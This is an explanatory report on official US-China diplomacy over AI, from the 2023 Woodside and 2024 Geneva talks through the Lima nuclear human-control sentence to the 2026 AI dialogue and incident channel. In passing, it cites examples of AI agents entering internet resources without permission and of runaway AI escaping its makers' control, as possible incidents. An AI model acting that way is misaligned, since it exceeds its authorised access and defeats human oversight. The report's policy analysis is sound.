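# Official talks between the United States and China on AI safety

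## What counts as an official dialogue on AI?

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold a standing dialogue on the risks and benefits of artificial intelligence (AI), with the next round due in November. They also agreed to set up a channel for telling each other about AI incidents.

The agreement came out of President Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, and the two governments announced it under different names. China's state news agency reported an "AI dialogue" (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue*, 2026), while the White House called it the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue". ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) gives both texts. Super intelligence usually means a machine far more capable than any person, but here it is only the Trump administration's name for AI in general. President Trump signed an order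 on September 29 that makes the federal government use the term, according to a Chinese state television report (CCTV News, *世界周刊丨中美AI “拐点*, 2026). The White House added that both leaders had agreed on it (AFP in Khaleej Times, *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents*, 2026). China's foreign ministry went less far, replying that it respected the American wording, according to a report in the Singapore newspaper Lianhe Zaobao (*中美同意建立AI对话机制*). The ministry's own text kept the ordinary Chinese word for AI.

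Journalists and analysts described the summit's result in ways that are hard to reconcile. ChinaTechNews likened the channel to a nuclear hotline. CBS News ran the headline *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Kelly, Mishra and Murphy wrote in *Before the first AI crisis* (2026) that the summit had ended "without a formal AI agreement". Much of the confusion comes from treating five kinds of arrangement as one, though they require very different things of a state.

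### Dialogue, channel, hotline, commitment, treaty

| Arrangement | Who takes part | What it binds a state to | If a state ignores it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official dialogue | Officials whom their governments authorise to speak for them | Attendance, and no particular result | The talks lapse |
| Incident channel | Contact points on each side, probably with technical staff | Notice of incidents above an agreed threshold | The other government learns late, or from the press |
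| Leaders' hotline | Heads of government or senior commanders | Keeping the line open; usually not answering it | A call in a crisis gets no reply |
| Political commitment | Leaders, in joint or parallel statements | Good faith, without legal force | Loss of reputation, and no legal remedy |
| Treaty | States, by signature and usually ratification | A duty under international law | A breach, after which the other party may suspend its own duties |

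A dialogue is official, or Track 1 in diplomats' language, when the participants represent their governments, whatever the meeting is called. On September 20, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng met in New York and discussed how to report serious AI incidents, according to Lianhe Zaobao. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) places the meeting within a round of economic and trade consultations. It still counts as an official exchange on AI because both men spoke for their governments. By contrast, UA.News' *China and US hold political dialogue ahead of APEC summit* (2026) lists American participants from political parties, business and strategy circles at the "China-US Political Dialogue" in Beijing on November 12. People in those roles cannot commit Washington to anything.

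Even an official dialogue is easy to end. The two governments held a first round of talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, but the arrangement did not survive the change of administration in Washington, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, a briefing on which agencies handle AI in the two capitals. Neither government had a legal duty to continue the talks.

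An incident channel is narrower: an agreed contact point through which one government tells the other about a serious AI incident. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told the American state broadcaster VOA that one likely trigger would be an AI agent getting into websites or other internet resources without permission. An AI agent is a system that takes actions on computers or networks with little human direction. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution gave the more serious example of an accidental AI-driven cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Triolo pointed out that the two governments would still have to agree on a threshold for notification. Until they do, not reporting an incident would not clearly break the agreement.

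A hotline is a permanent direct link between leaders or militaries for use in a crisis. The model is the line between Moscow and Washington, which the two governments agreed on in June 1963 and opened that August, after the Cuban missile crisis had shown how slowly their messages travelled. People call it the "red telephone", although, as CCTV News explains, it was an encrypted telegraph system and had no telephone. OpenAI's head of global policy, Chris Lehane, used the phrase for what he would like to see between the United States and China on AI. The September channel is something else. CBS News reported it separately from the military crisis communications on which the two governments agreed to speed up work, and the two militaries already have a Defense Telephone Link. The two kinds of link could still meet in a bad enough case. Melanie Sisson of Brookings told VOA that news of an incident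 touching nuclear command systems should reach both leaders quickly. (How well such lines have worked is a separate matter, and the record is mixed.)

The talks have so far come closest to substance in political commitments. In Lima in November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Human control means that a person, not an AI system, makes a given decision, but governments dispute how much involvement that requires. Both governments announced the statement, so critics can quote it if either departs from it.

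After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November 2026, Bessent told CNBC that the two leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made using AI. No written statement after the talks contained this pledge, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Trump announced "joint guardrails" on AI but did not say what they would be or when the two governments would negotiate them, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). A promise that rests on one official's interview is among the weakest kinds of political commitment, because the other side can deny it or remember it differently, and no text exists to settle the point.

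The United States and China have no treaty on AI. According to an article on China-US Focus, a website about US-China relations, a treaty is unlikely any time soon, and parallel statements are little more promising because they would be hard to verify and enforce. Verification means checking that another party keeps its promise. A treaty does not by itself make this possible. It gives the injured party grounds for a legal complaint, but the complaint is of little use if that party cannot show what happened.

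### Talks that bind nobody, and steps that build confidence

Unofficial talks run alongside the official ones. Track 2 dialogues bring together scholars and former officials, while Track 1.5 dialogues also include serving officials who attend in a private capacity. A typical example is the digital economy dialogue that the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, an American non-profit organisation, and the China-U.S. Green Fund convened in Beijing in October 2025. It was the eighth in a series, and former officials and experts from universities, think tanks and industry took part in off-the-record discussion. The resulting *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy Consensus Agreement* (National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, 2025) is an agreement among the participants and does not bind either government.

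That freedom is also the attraction of Track 2 talks, because participants can try out ideas that no official could yet propose, and officials at home can then adopt or disown them. China-US Focus predicted that the most productive talks on AI and military security would take place outside government. But even a good idea from Track 2 has no effect until someone with authority adopts it.

A confidence-building measure is a step, such as giving notice or exchanging information, that aims to reduce the fear of attack without limiting weapons. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, said that the AI dialogue could serve as one. The incident channel also fits the definition, and neither would limit what either country can build.

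The same holds for what Bessent outlined on November 10. He expected the two governments to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Model evaluation means testing an AI model for dangerous abilities or behaviour, usually before release. The most relevant models here are frontier models, the most capable general AI models at a given time, so which models qualify changes as the technology advances. The official US definition is also partly secret. Under an executive order of June 2026, American security agencies use a classified test of a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks to decide whether it is a "covered frontier model", so Chinese negotiators cannot know exactly which models the term covers.

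### "AI safety" and *anquan*

In English, "safety" concerns accidents, such as a system doing harm its makers never intended, while "security" concerns threats, such as hackers, spies or hostile armies. The everyday Chinese word *anquan* (安全) covers both, so readers have to work out from the context which is meant.

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) can mean "safety" or "security", and one official document translates it both ways. In September 2024, TC260, China's national standards committee for cybersecurity, issued the 人工智能安全治理框架, titled in English the *AI Safety Governance Framework (V1.0)*. The English title uses "safety", but the first principle, 发展和安全并重, is translated as "putting equal emphasis on development and security". The translator had to choose each time because the Chinese text did not determine which English word to use.

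Lianhe Zaobao's account of the September 20 meeting uses *anquan* to mean both "safety" and "security" in a single sentence. It reports that the two sides discussed an "AI *anquan*" notification mechanism for major incidents that rise to the level of "national *anquan*". Most translators would write "AI safety" for the first phrase and "national security" for the second. "AI security" would be just as correct for the first, but it would suggest a mechanism for reporting attacks as well as accidents.

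This matters for the talks because a promise to cooperate on *anquan* can cover a wide range of subjects. Version 2.0 of the TC260 framework, from 2025, covers dangers that American researchers would also list: misuse of AI for cyberattacks or for chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, and loss of control. But China's rules for chatbots also treat a reply that challenges the Communist Party's rule as an *anquan* risk. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) cited the internet regulator's standards to argue that parts of the Chinese state's idea of AI safety are "fundamentally unsafe by the standards of freer societies". Some Chinese academics extend the word to other subjects. In CSIS's *What Topics Can Be Discussed in the China-U.S. Artificial Intelligence Dialogue*, a translated essay, researchers at Tsinghua University in Beijing recommended that the talks cover "non-traditional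 security fields", including the use of AI against crime and terrorism.

The American use of "AI safety" is not stable either. The government's main testing centre, formerly the U.S. AI Safety Institute, is now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The June 2026 order deals with cyber abilities that affect national security and mostly leaves out general AI safety, so an American official who says "AI safety" today may well mean the risk of hacking.

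The word "rules" also means different things in the two countries. China's internet regulator requires security assessments from developers of the large models behind public AI services, and it must clear each service. In the United States, the June order encourages developers to give the government up to 30 days of access before release, but a company may decline. Neither country's rules apply in the other. When reports mention "AI safety rules" between the two countries, they mean rules that someone hopes the governments will agree on.

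The September texts avoid most of this problem. In the sentences that set up the dialogue and the channel, both governments wrote of "risks", "benefits" and "incidents", and neither used "safety" or *anquan*. That made agreement easier, but it left open which incidents count. *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, by Godek and Elmgren, proposes four tasks for a standing dialogue and puts shared definitions first, ahead of any notification procedure. That order seems right, because two governments cannot reliably report incidents to each other if they disagree about what an incident is.

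### Who can speak for each government

No single agency owns AI in either capital. In Washington four bodies matter most for the talks:

- The White House sets the president's position, and its National Security Council led the 2024 talks together with the State Department.
- The Treasury has the lead in practice, because Bessent runs the trade negotiations out of which the new dialogue grew.
- The State Department conducts diplomacy, and its arms control bureau deals with deterrence and the risk of escalation.
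- The Commerce Department houses CAISI and administers export controls, the US rules that restrict the sale of advanced chips and chipmaking tools to China.

In Beijing the work falls to more hands:

- The Ministry of Foreign Affairs represents China in international AI talks and led its delegation in 2024.
- The Ministry of Commerce handles China's own export controls and its answers to American ones; in November 2026 it threatened countermeasures against new US curbs, as The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reported.
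- The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology makes industrial policy and technical standards.
- The Ministry of Science and Technology funds research and has sent a vice minister to international meetings on AI safety.
- The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, controls online content, data and algorithms, and clears AI services for public use.

The science, industry and internet bodies took part in the 2024 talks only to support the foreign ministry, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. Vice Premier He Lifeng, who outranks the ministers, negotiates trade with Bessent.

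A body that can take part in talks may not be able to carry out what it agrees to. Asia Society describes an "expertise-authority gap" on both sides. CAISI knows how to test a frontier model but cannot delay its release. China's foreign ministry can promise a great deal in talks, but it lacks the rank to direct the internet regulator, the planning agency or the army, and it relies on outside experts to judge what a particular model can do.

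## What did the first official talks achieve?

On November 15, 2023, Presidents Biden and Xi met in Woodside, California, and agreed that their governments would hold talks on AI. By the time Biden left office fourteen months later, officials had met for those talks once. The two countries had also backed each other's resolutions on AI at the United Nations, and in Lima they had published nearly identical sentences about human control of nuclear weapons. Those sentences contained the only specific promise about AI from this period, a narrow one.

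Most of what the public knows about these meetings comes from readouts, the official summaries that governments publish afterwards. Each government chooses what to mention, but comparing the two sides' readouts still helps. If the same words appear in both, officials probably negotiated them. If a phrase appears in only one, the other government may have objected to it or cared less about it.

### Woodside, November 2023

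The White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2023) has one sentence on AI, in which the two presidents endorsed government talks as a way to "address the risks of advanced AI systems and improve AI safety". According to *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden* (2023), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, they agreed to strengthen dialogue and cooperation in areas including "China-U.S. government talks on AI" and a working group on narcotics, but the sentence listing these areas does not mention risk or safety.

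At the summit, Xi named AI, along with climate change, as a field where the two countries had common interests. He also complained that American export controls, investment screening and sanctions "seriously hurt China's legitimate interests". The American officials therefore left with a mandate to discuss the dangers of AI, while the Chinese officials had a broader mandate to discuss AI, which for them included the chips that the United States would not sell to China.

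The Los Angeles Times reported in May 2026 that Xi and his foreign minister seemed convinced at Woodside that the two countries needed a channel for communicating in AI emergencies. Neither government mentioned such a channel in its official summary of the meeting.

The Biden administration had hoped for more on nuclear weapons. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, had suggested requiring "a human in the loop for command, control and deployment" of them, according to Deccan Herald's *US will try to bring China into arms control talks*. The Woodside summit did not lead even to formal discussions of such a rule, according to a New York Times report quoted in Lawfare's *Too Much Too Soon*. Biden's aides said instead that Sullivan would keep talking with Wang Yi, China's chief foreign affairs official. Nuclear weapons therefore stayed with Sullivan and Wang, who reported directly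 to their presidents, while a new meeting of experts took up AI.

### Geneva, May 2024

The experts met in Geneva on May 14, 2024. Tarun Chhabra, who handled technology at the National Security Council, and Seth Center, the State Department's acting envoy for critical and emerging technology, led the American delegation. They brought colleagues from the White House, the State Department and the Commerce Department, according to the White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (2024).

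Yang Tao, the head of the foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese delegation, according to Geopolitechs' translation of the ministry's readout. It included officials from the science ministry, the industry ministry, the internet regulator, the state planning agency and the Communist Party's foreign affairs office. Neither government listed anyone from its defence ministry.

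The day before the talks, the White House had announced only that the two governments would exchange views on how each understood and sought to address the risks of advanced AI. Afterwards, each government published its own summary. China's appeared in English on the government's website as *China, U.S. hold first meeting of inter-governmental dialogue on AI* (2024), a report by the state broadcaster CGTN.

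| Subject | American statement | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Tone of the talks | "Candid and constructive" | "In-depth, professional and constructive" |
| Benefits of AI | Sustainable development in rich and poor countries | Economic and social development |
| International rules | A global consensus on "safe, secure, and trustworthy" AI | A global framework, with the United Nations as the main channel |
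| Complaint | Misuse of AI, "including by the PRC" (China) | American "restrictions and repression" in AI |
| Next step | Open lines of communication on AI risk and safety | Carrying out what the presidents had agreed at Woodside |

The meeting produced no decisions or joint statement, as observers had expected, according to China-US Focus' *China and the United States Begin Official AI Dialogue* (2024). Each government reported the complaint it had made and left out the one it had received. The two complaints appeared together only later, in news reports such as PBS's *In first AI dialogue, US cites misuse of AI by China*.

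People who attended have since described a worse meeting than either summary suggests. Four of them told the Los Angeles Times that a large American delegation arrived with high hopes and soon lost them. They said the Chinese officials dismissed American worries about runaway AI (systems that escape their makers' control) as academic and almost theoretical, then turned the conversation to export controls. McGuire, who led policy on China and AI at Biden's National Security Council, similarly wrote in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* that the United States sent leading technical experts while China sent diplomats who complained about chips.

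The Chinese readout supports part of this, since it records the protest against American restrictions. According to the readout, the two sides also exchanged views on the risks of AI, and both recognised that those risks exist. The Chinese delegation may have taken fraud or faulty software seriously while dismissing loss of control, but the readout is too vague to confirm that. The former officials who have criticised the meeting under their own names are American. Public comment from the Chinese side came mainly through state media, such as Global Times' *China, US engage in in-depth, professional and constructive exchanges on AI* (2024), which cited experts who said that American "hegemony" was undermining cooperation.

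McGuire's contrast between experts and diplomats also needs some qualification. China's delegation included several bodies that fund or regulate AI, although they were there to support the foreign ministry. A White House official and a State Department envoy led the American team. The delegations may have differed less in who came than in what their governments had told them to discuss, and sending more engineers next time would not by itself change those instructions.

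*How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) also calls the Geneva talks a mismatch, and adds that they focused on military uses of AI. The second claim is doubtful, because neither government mentioned military AI in its summary and it would have been an odd focus for talks without the defence ministries.

American officials disagree about why their Chinese counterparts treated the loss of control over AI as theoretical. Sullivan thinks the reaction was sincere. He told the Los Angeles Times that Chinese leaders were less focused than Americans on artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a machine that can do any intellectual work a person can, and more interested in spreading existing AI through the economy. Loss of control therefore seemed abstract to them. Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department and took part in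 the Geneva talks, doubts that Beijing is uninterested in AGI or unaware of its risks. If Sullivan is right, evidence of danger from real systems could make later talks easier. Such evidence would matter less than what Washington offered or threatened if the Chinese delegation was bargaining, as Remler's view implies.

Sullivan (2026) judged the Geneva meeting less harshly than the four attendees did. In *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*, he conceded that it had no significant results but wrote that the two sides identified critical areas of risk that needed further work. He did not name those areas, and the further work required a second meeting.

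### The second round that never took place

In late August 2024 Sullivan travelled to China for two days of talks with Wang Yi. They agreed to arrange a second round of the AI dialogue, according to the Chinese press release translated in Geopolitechs' *China and the US agreed to hold the 2nd intergovernmental dialogue*. China Daily reported that the round would take place "at an appropriate time", which in diplomatic language usually means that no date has been set. The White House's *Readout of National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan's Meeting* (2024) mentioned "next steps" on the Woodside commitments, including AI safety and risk, but not a second round.

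The second round of talks almost certainly never happened. Neither government announced one, and McGuire, who would have known, describes the Geneva meeting as the only such dialogue held under Biden. When the presidents met in Lima that November, both governments described a "candid and constructive" dialogue on AI but didn't mention a second meeting.

It is less clear why no second round took place. The American election was ten weeks away when Sullivan and Wang spoke, and neither side had much reason to hurry back to a discussion that had gone badly. The public record does not show that either government refused. China's government announced a second round that the American government did not mention, so this episode does not fully fit the usual account, in which the United States is keen to talk and China is reluctant. But the announcement took little effort, and China may have wanted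 a regular forum in which to press its case on chips.

### Two resolutions at the United Nations

The two countries found it easier to agree in New York, where the UN General Assembly adopted two resolutions on AI in 2024. The United States led the first, *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems for sustainable development*, which passed in March. The Assembly encouraged countries to develop rules for safe AI and called on them not to use systems they could not operate in line with human rights law. China led the second, *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence*, which passed in July. In this one, the Assembly asked for help for developing countries that lack the skills and computing infrastructure to use AI, and favoured an open and non-discriminatory business environment.

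China and the United States each co-sponsored the other's resolution, and both governments mentioned this in their readouts from Lima.

Supporting each other's resolutions was a real courtesy between rivals, but neither country had to give way, because General Assembly resolutions are recommendations and these two concern only civilian AI. The United States could endorse an open business environment while keeping its export controls, and China could endorse human rights in AI while still requiring chatbots to follow the Party's line. The two countries also used the resolutions to continue their argument from Geneva more politely, with the United States asking for safe systems and China for access to technology.

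### The Lima sentence

Biden and Xi met for the last time as presidents in Lima on November 16, 2024. The White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024) says they "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The English wording in the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden in Lima* (2024) is identical, except that it uses "stressed" instead of "affirmed". Officials had almost certainly agreed on the wording in advance.

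The sentence does not mention AI, so the reader has to infer it from the surrounding paragraph, which is about AI in both documents. The state news agency Xinhua made the meaning explicit in *Xi, Biden affirm need to enhance international AI cooperation* (2024), which reported that the presidents wanted human control "instead of AI".

The American readout also has a second, looser sentence, in which the leaders stressed the need to develop military AI "in a prudent and responsible manner". China's main readout lacks it, which might look like a disagreement. But the sentence does appear, in slightly different words, in China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *An Overview of the Meeting Between Chinese and US Presidents in Lima* (2024), which the ministry published less than four hours later. Whoever wrote the main readout probably just cut it. (This is a useful warning against reading too much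 into a gap in a single document.)

The sentence on nuclear weapons requires human control over the decision to use one, but not over anything that comes before or after that decision. Suppose an AI system examines satellite data and concludes that missiles are on their way. A second system ranks the possible responses, and a leader with eight minutes to choose approves the top one. Both governments could say they had kept their word because a person made the decision, even if the leader had no independent way to tell whether the warning was real. The sentence also does not define "human control" or apply to conventional weapons.

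Other descriptions of the promise are broader than its text. The Los Angeles Times wrote that the two countries had agreed to keep AI out of the "command and control" of nuclear weapons. That term normally covers all the sensors, communications and procedures through which leaders direct their forces, and the presidents did not promise to keep AI out of those. Sullivan's earlier formula, a human in the loop for command, control and deployment, would have gone further than the Lima agreement. The United States had already gone further on its own in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, in which the Pentagon promised to keep a human in the loop for all actions critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons, as well as for the decision itself.

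For Washington, the Lima sentence repeated part of an existing policy, but China's agreement to it was new. At the time of the Geneva meeting, Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, said that China's military had made no pledge like the American one (Keaten, 2024, *Top US and Chinese officials begin talks on AI in Geneva*). He thought strict human control of nuclear weapons was "a low bar to clear".

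### Why a low bar took a year

Sullivan says the language took more than a year to negotiate, for two reasons. Chinese officials are habitually sceptical of American proposals to reduce risk, which he has said elsewhere they tend to see as a trap. Russia had also opposed similar language in multilateral bodies, so China would open a visible gap with Moscow by accepting it in a bilateral deal with the United States.

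China had also passed up an earlier chance to accept the principle. At Sullivan's briefing in Lima, a reporter pointed out that China had recently declined to sign a text from a conference in Seoul that, in the reporter's summary, ruled out AI in nuclear launches, and asked what had changed. Sullivan replied that he could not speak for Beijing's decision-making and said only that the two countries had not had this agreement at Woodside and now did, according to the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024). There are two possible explanations, though neither has direct evidence. Xi may have preferred to make the promise directly to an American president, as an equal, rather than join dozens of others in signing a document someone else had written. Biden's approaching departure may also have helped, since a farewell meeting is expected to produce a result.

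Sullivan told reporters that he saw no imminent risk of anyone handing nuclear weapons over to AI. He worried about the long-term risk that two countries with large nuclear forces and advanced AI might be unable to agree on "basically anything" in either field. He later called the first agreement "a breaking of the seal", and on this view its existence mattered more than its content.

MacCarthy and Schonander see less in the promise to keep people in charge of nuclear weapons. They point out that neither government made its restraint depend on the other's. Each already thought it wise to keep people in charge, and the diplomats negotiated only when and where to say so. McGuire thinks the promise was sensible and important but doubts that it can lead to much else. He thinks nuclear weapons are probably "a class of one", because there is no other military capability for which both countries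 would willingly give up the advantages of AI.

The way the sentence came about supports the sceptics. The two governments could agree on it without a working dialogue on AI because nobody had to explain how a model works, define an incident or disclose a test result. It needed only political authority, which Sullivan and Wang had and the officials in Geneva mostly lacked. (No public document shows that the wording came out of the Sullivan-Wang talks, but the arrangement after Woodside makes it likely.) An agreement on how to test dangerous models would need political authority, technical knowledge and many meetings. The Lima sentence is good evidence that China will accept a shared principle on AI that requires little of it, but very little evidence about whether China or the United States would accept one that requires more.

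### The handover

A reporter in Lima asked Sullivan whether he had any assurance that Trump, who had won the election eleven days earlier, would carry out the AI agreement or anything else the presidents had discussed. Sullivan said that he "obviously" did not, and that every outgoing administration tries to leave things in good order before the next one makes its own decisions. Xi said that China was ready to keep up dialogue and cooperation with the incoming government.

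In May 2024, a week after the Geneva meeting, a commentary from RSIS (2024), a school of international studies in Singapore, had already warned that a new Trump administration might suspend the AI talks.

Sullivan says that during the transition he told Trump's team that they "should really pick up that dialogue". He says their view of AI was "far more laissez-faire" than his own and they did not seem particularly interested. This is one man's recollection, given to a newspaper eighteen months later, about political opponents who replaced him. But it is consistent with the fact that the second round Wang and Sullivan had discussed in August still had no date when Trump took office on January 20, 2025.

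## What have the two governments agreed since talks resumed?

Biden's officials set no date for another round of talks, and the dialogue stopped for more than a year. Since resuming talks in 2026, the two governments have agreed in writing on two things, a standing dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents. American officials have described further agreements, including a promise about AI in war, but China's published accounts of the meetings do not include them.

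### Why Washington came back to the subject

The Trump administration changed its mind about talks in large part because of one AI model, Claude Mythos Preview, which the American company Anthropic introduced in spring 2026. People in government and industry came to see it as an unprecedented cyberweapon. They feared that it could get into government databases, banks and healthcare systems, according to the Los Angeles Times. Officials told the newspaper that before Trump's visit to Beijing in May, alarm in both capitals had led to quiet discussions about an emergency channel. Sullivan, who had found Trump's team uninterested during the transition, said that this had "all changed in the past few weeks".

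Mythos probably made the danger easier to discuss than it had been in Geneva, where, by American accounts, Chinese officials had treated runaway AI as a theoretical worry. People can worry about a model that can break into hospital records in either country without believing in runaway AI. If that worry is what moved Beijing, Sullivan was right to think its earlier indifference was sincere.

Remler, the former State Department official, suggested another motive for Beijing to talk, the fear of falling behind. He said Mythos had impressed many Chinese technologists "to the point of despair", and that some leaders of Chinese AI labs thought they might never catch their American competitors. A government with that fear has reason to talk, if only to slow its rival or bargain over chips. The evidence for alarm in Beijing comes mostly from American officials, so it is hard to say which fear weighed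 more.

Talks had little support in Washington too. Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, said in May that there was "almost no support from U.S. policymakers" for formal discussions with China on governing AI, because they saw a winner-take-all race. A senior official nonetheless told reporters on the Sunday before the summit that the White House wanted "to open up a conversation" about a channel. What form it would take and how formal it would be were still undecided.

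Chinese state media and commentators later claimed that Washington had asked for talks because it feared that China was gaining the upper hand in AI, particularly after China formed partnerships with 28 countries at a conference in Shanghai on July 17 (Asia Times, 2026). Those partnerships do not explain the request well, since American officials were already discussing a channel in May.

### Beijing, May 2026

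Trump visited Beijing from May 13 to 15. China then announced a new AI dialogue with the United States, Geopolitechs reported, but the American account of the visit included little about AI. The White House released its fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), on May 17. A news agency's summary of it, Hindustan Times' *White House fact sheet on Trump's China visit cites Iran agreement*, covers aircraft, beef, soybeans, rare earths, Iran and North Korea but has no item on AI.

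Outside assessments of the meeting were modest. The Heritage Foundation's *Predictability Without Breakthrough* (2026) found few major new deals of any kind. A warmer commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai (2026) credited the meeting with helping to bring AI into "a more pragmatic framework for bilateral strategic dialogue", which describes better conditions for talks more than a result. In *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, a forum from Stanford University's DigiChina, specialists discussed the "uncertain promise" of the consultation channels the governments had just announced.

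The visit gave the two governments a reason to keep meeting. They set up boards on trade and investment, and Trump invited Xi to Washington for the autumn. Reuters reported on July 21 that the governments were planning an AI dialogue. Asia Times expected two AI subjects, the risks of frontier models and the protection of intellectual property, to top the agenda for Xi's visit.

### New York, September 20

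Bessent and He Lifeng held the first exchange on AI a few days before Xi's visit, during the eighth round of trade consultations. Jamieson Greer, the US Trade Representative, also took part.

Before the meeting, Bessent told the American news site Axios that he was willing to discuss how to avoid shared risks and how to keep the two countries' systems from splitting apart, as reported in ifeng's *美财长：美方愿与中方讨论人工智能“共同风险* (2026). He expected the talks to cover both open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and closed-weight models, whose weights their makers do not release. The two sides planned to spend a few hours in total on AI, trade, rare earths and other economic matters.

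Neither government wanted to slow AI development. The Trump administration had rejected calls from the industry for a slower pace, and that same week China's foreign ministry criticised the American companies making those calls and warned against spreading panic. This ruled out limits on development from the start, but the negotiators could still discuss warnings and exchanges of information, and they later agreed to roughly that.

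China Daily's report on the New York talks has one sentence on AI, after the paragraphs on trade. Four days later, the Ministry of Commerce added that He and Bessent, as the lead officials for their countries, had held the "first dialogue" on AI under the trade consultation mechanism (Wallstreetcn's *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话* has the Chinese text). Officials had already discussed AI in Geneva in 2024, so this was the first dialogue only under the trade mechanism. The headline of Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) omits the mechanism, so a reader who didn't know about Geneva would think the talks had begun in New York.

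The ministry also said that China would handle the follow-up within the trade mechanism. That kept a vice premier in charge, whereas in 2024 China had sent the head of a ministry department. But a dispute over tariffs or rare earths could now interrupt the AI talks as well.

Phoenix TV, a Hong Kong broadcaster, reported on September 21 that Bessent had told CNBC the two sides had agreed to open a hotline or "incident line" for AI security incidents, and that senior officials would meet again in Shenzhen in about two months. The governments had therefore settled on the idea of a channel before Xi reached Washington on September 23. The presidents then endorsed it in writing.

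### The two texts from Washington

The two governments published their results separately and did not issue a joint document. The White House released its results late on Friday, September 25, in *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). Tulsa Today's *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) reprinted the main points. The Chinese list, *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), came out several hours after the White House's.

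| Point | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Name | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Status | The two countries "established" it | The two sides "agree on the establishment" of it |
| Purpose | To "exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI" | The same words, with "AI" for "SI" |
| Next exchange | "By November 2026" | "In November 2026" |
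| Channel | "A bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | The same words, with "AI" for "SI" |
| Terminology | The leaders "agreed to use the term 'super intelligence'" | No such item |

Apart from the name, the American and Chinese sentences on the dialogue and the channel match so closely that officials must have negotiated them. The other differences are small. In the American version, the dialogue already exists, while in the Chinese version, the two sides have agreed to create it. The American version also sets a deadline for the next exchange, while the Chinese version specifies a month.

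Neither text names anyone to run the dialogue or sets an agenda, and a government could meet its duty to "exchange views" by sending someone only to state its disagreement. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) pointed out that it was unclear what each side would have to tell the other through the channel. Neither list mentions intellectual property in its passages on AI, though Asia Times had expected it near the top of the agenda.

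AI was also fairly minor in Beijing's presentation. The ministry listed it seventh of eight items, between cooperation against drugs and the loan of two giant pandas to Atlanta. Below the list, the ministry added that the two militaries would conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible".

### Did Xi agree to "super intelligence"?

In a speech to the United Nations on September 22, Trump introduced the new name and repeated his opposition to regulating AI. He said that "artificial intelligence" undersold the technology and that he hoped other countries would adopt "super intelligence", according to Lianhe Zaobao's *中国外交部：尊重美方“超级智能”提法*.

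Trump's own account of Xi's view was weaker than the agreement the White House announced. According to The Straits Times' *China says it ‘respects’ Trump’s ‘super intelligence’ switch from AI*, Trump wrote on social media after the talks that Xi "seemed to like" the new name, which does not establish that Xi agreed to adopt it as government policy.

The foreign ministry spokesperson who said on September 26 that China respected the American wording neither confirmed nor denied that Xi had agreed to anything. But the spokesperson ended the reply by suggesting that the parties could keep talking and "seek consensus" as AI develops, which suggests that the presidents had not already reached one. The phrase appears in both the English version, Xinhua's *China respects U.S. choice on what term to use for artificial intelligence* (2026), and the Chinese original (寻求共识), which the Communist Party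 journal Qiushi carried as *外交部发言人就人工智能问题答记者问* (2026).

The most likely explanation is that Xi didn't object to the term in person and his government then chose not to use it. Trump still told reporters on November 20 that Xi liked the name, but China's account of their meeting the day before again used "AI".

The disagreement has little practical effect as long as both governments mean the same technology. It would matter if an American official took "SI" in its usual sense, because a channel for incidents involving superhuman machines would carry no reports today. The episode is more useful for judging how reliable the sources are. The White House recorded as a joint agreement something that China would only say it "respects". That is a reason to be cautious about American officials' accounts of other agreements that China has not published.

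### Bessent's account of the purpose

The September texts give almost no reason for the dialogue. Bessent gave several on November 10, in a speech in New York to the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations. He said the dialogue should guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", The Straits Times reported. He expected the two governments to compare methods of testing advanced models and exchange practices for "keeping human judgment firmly in command".

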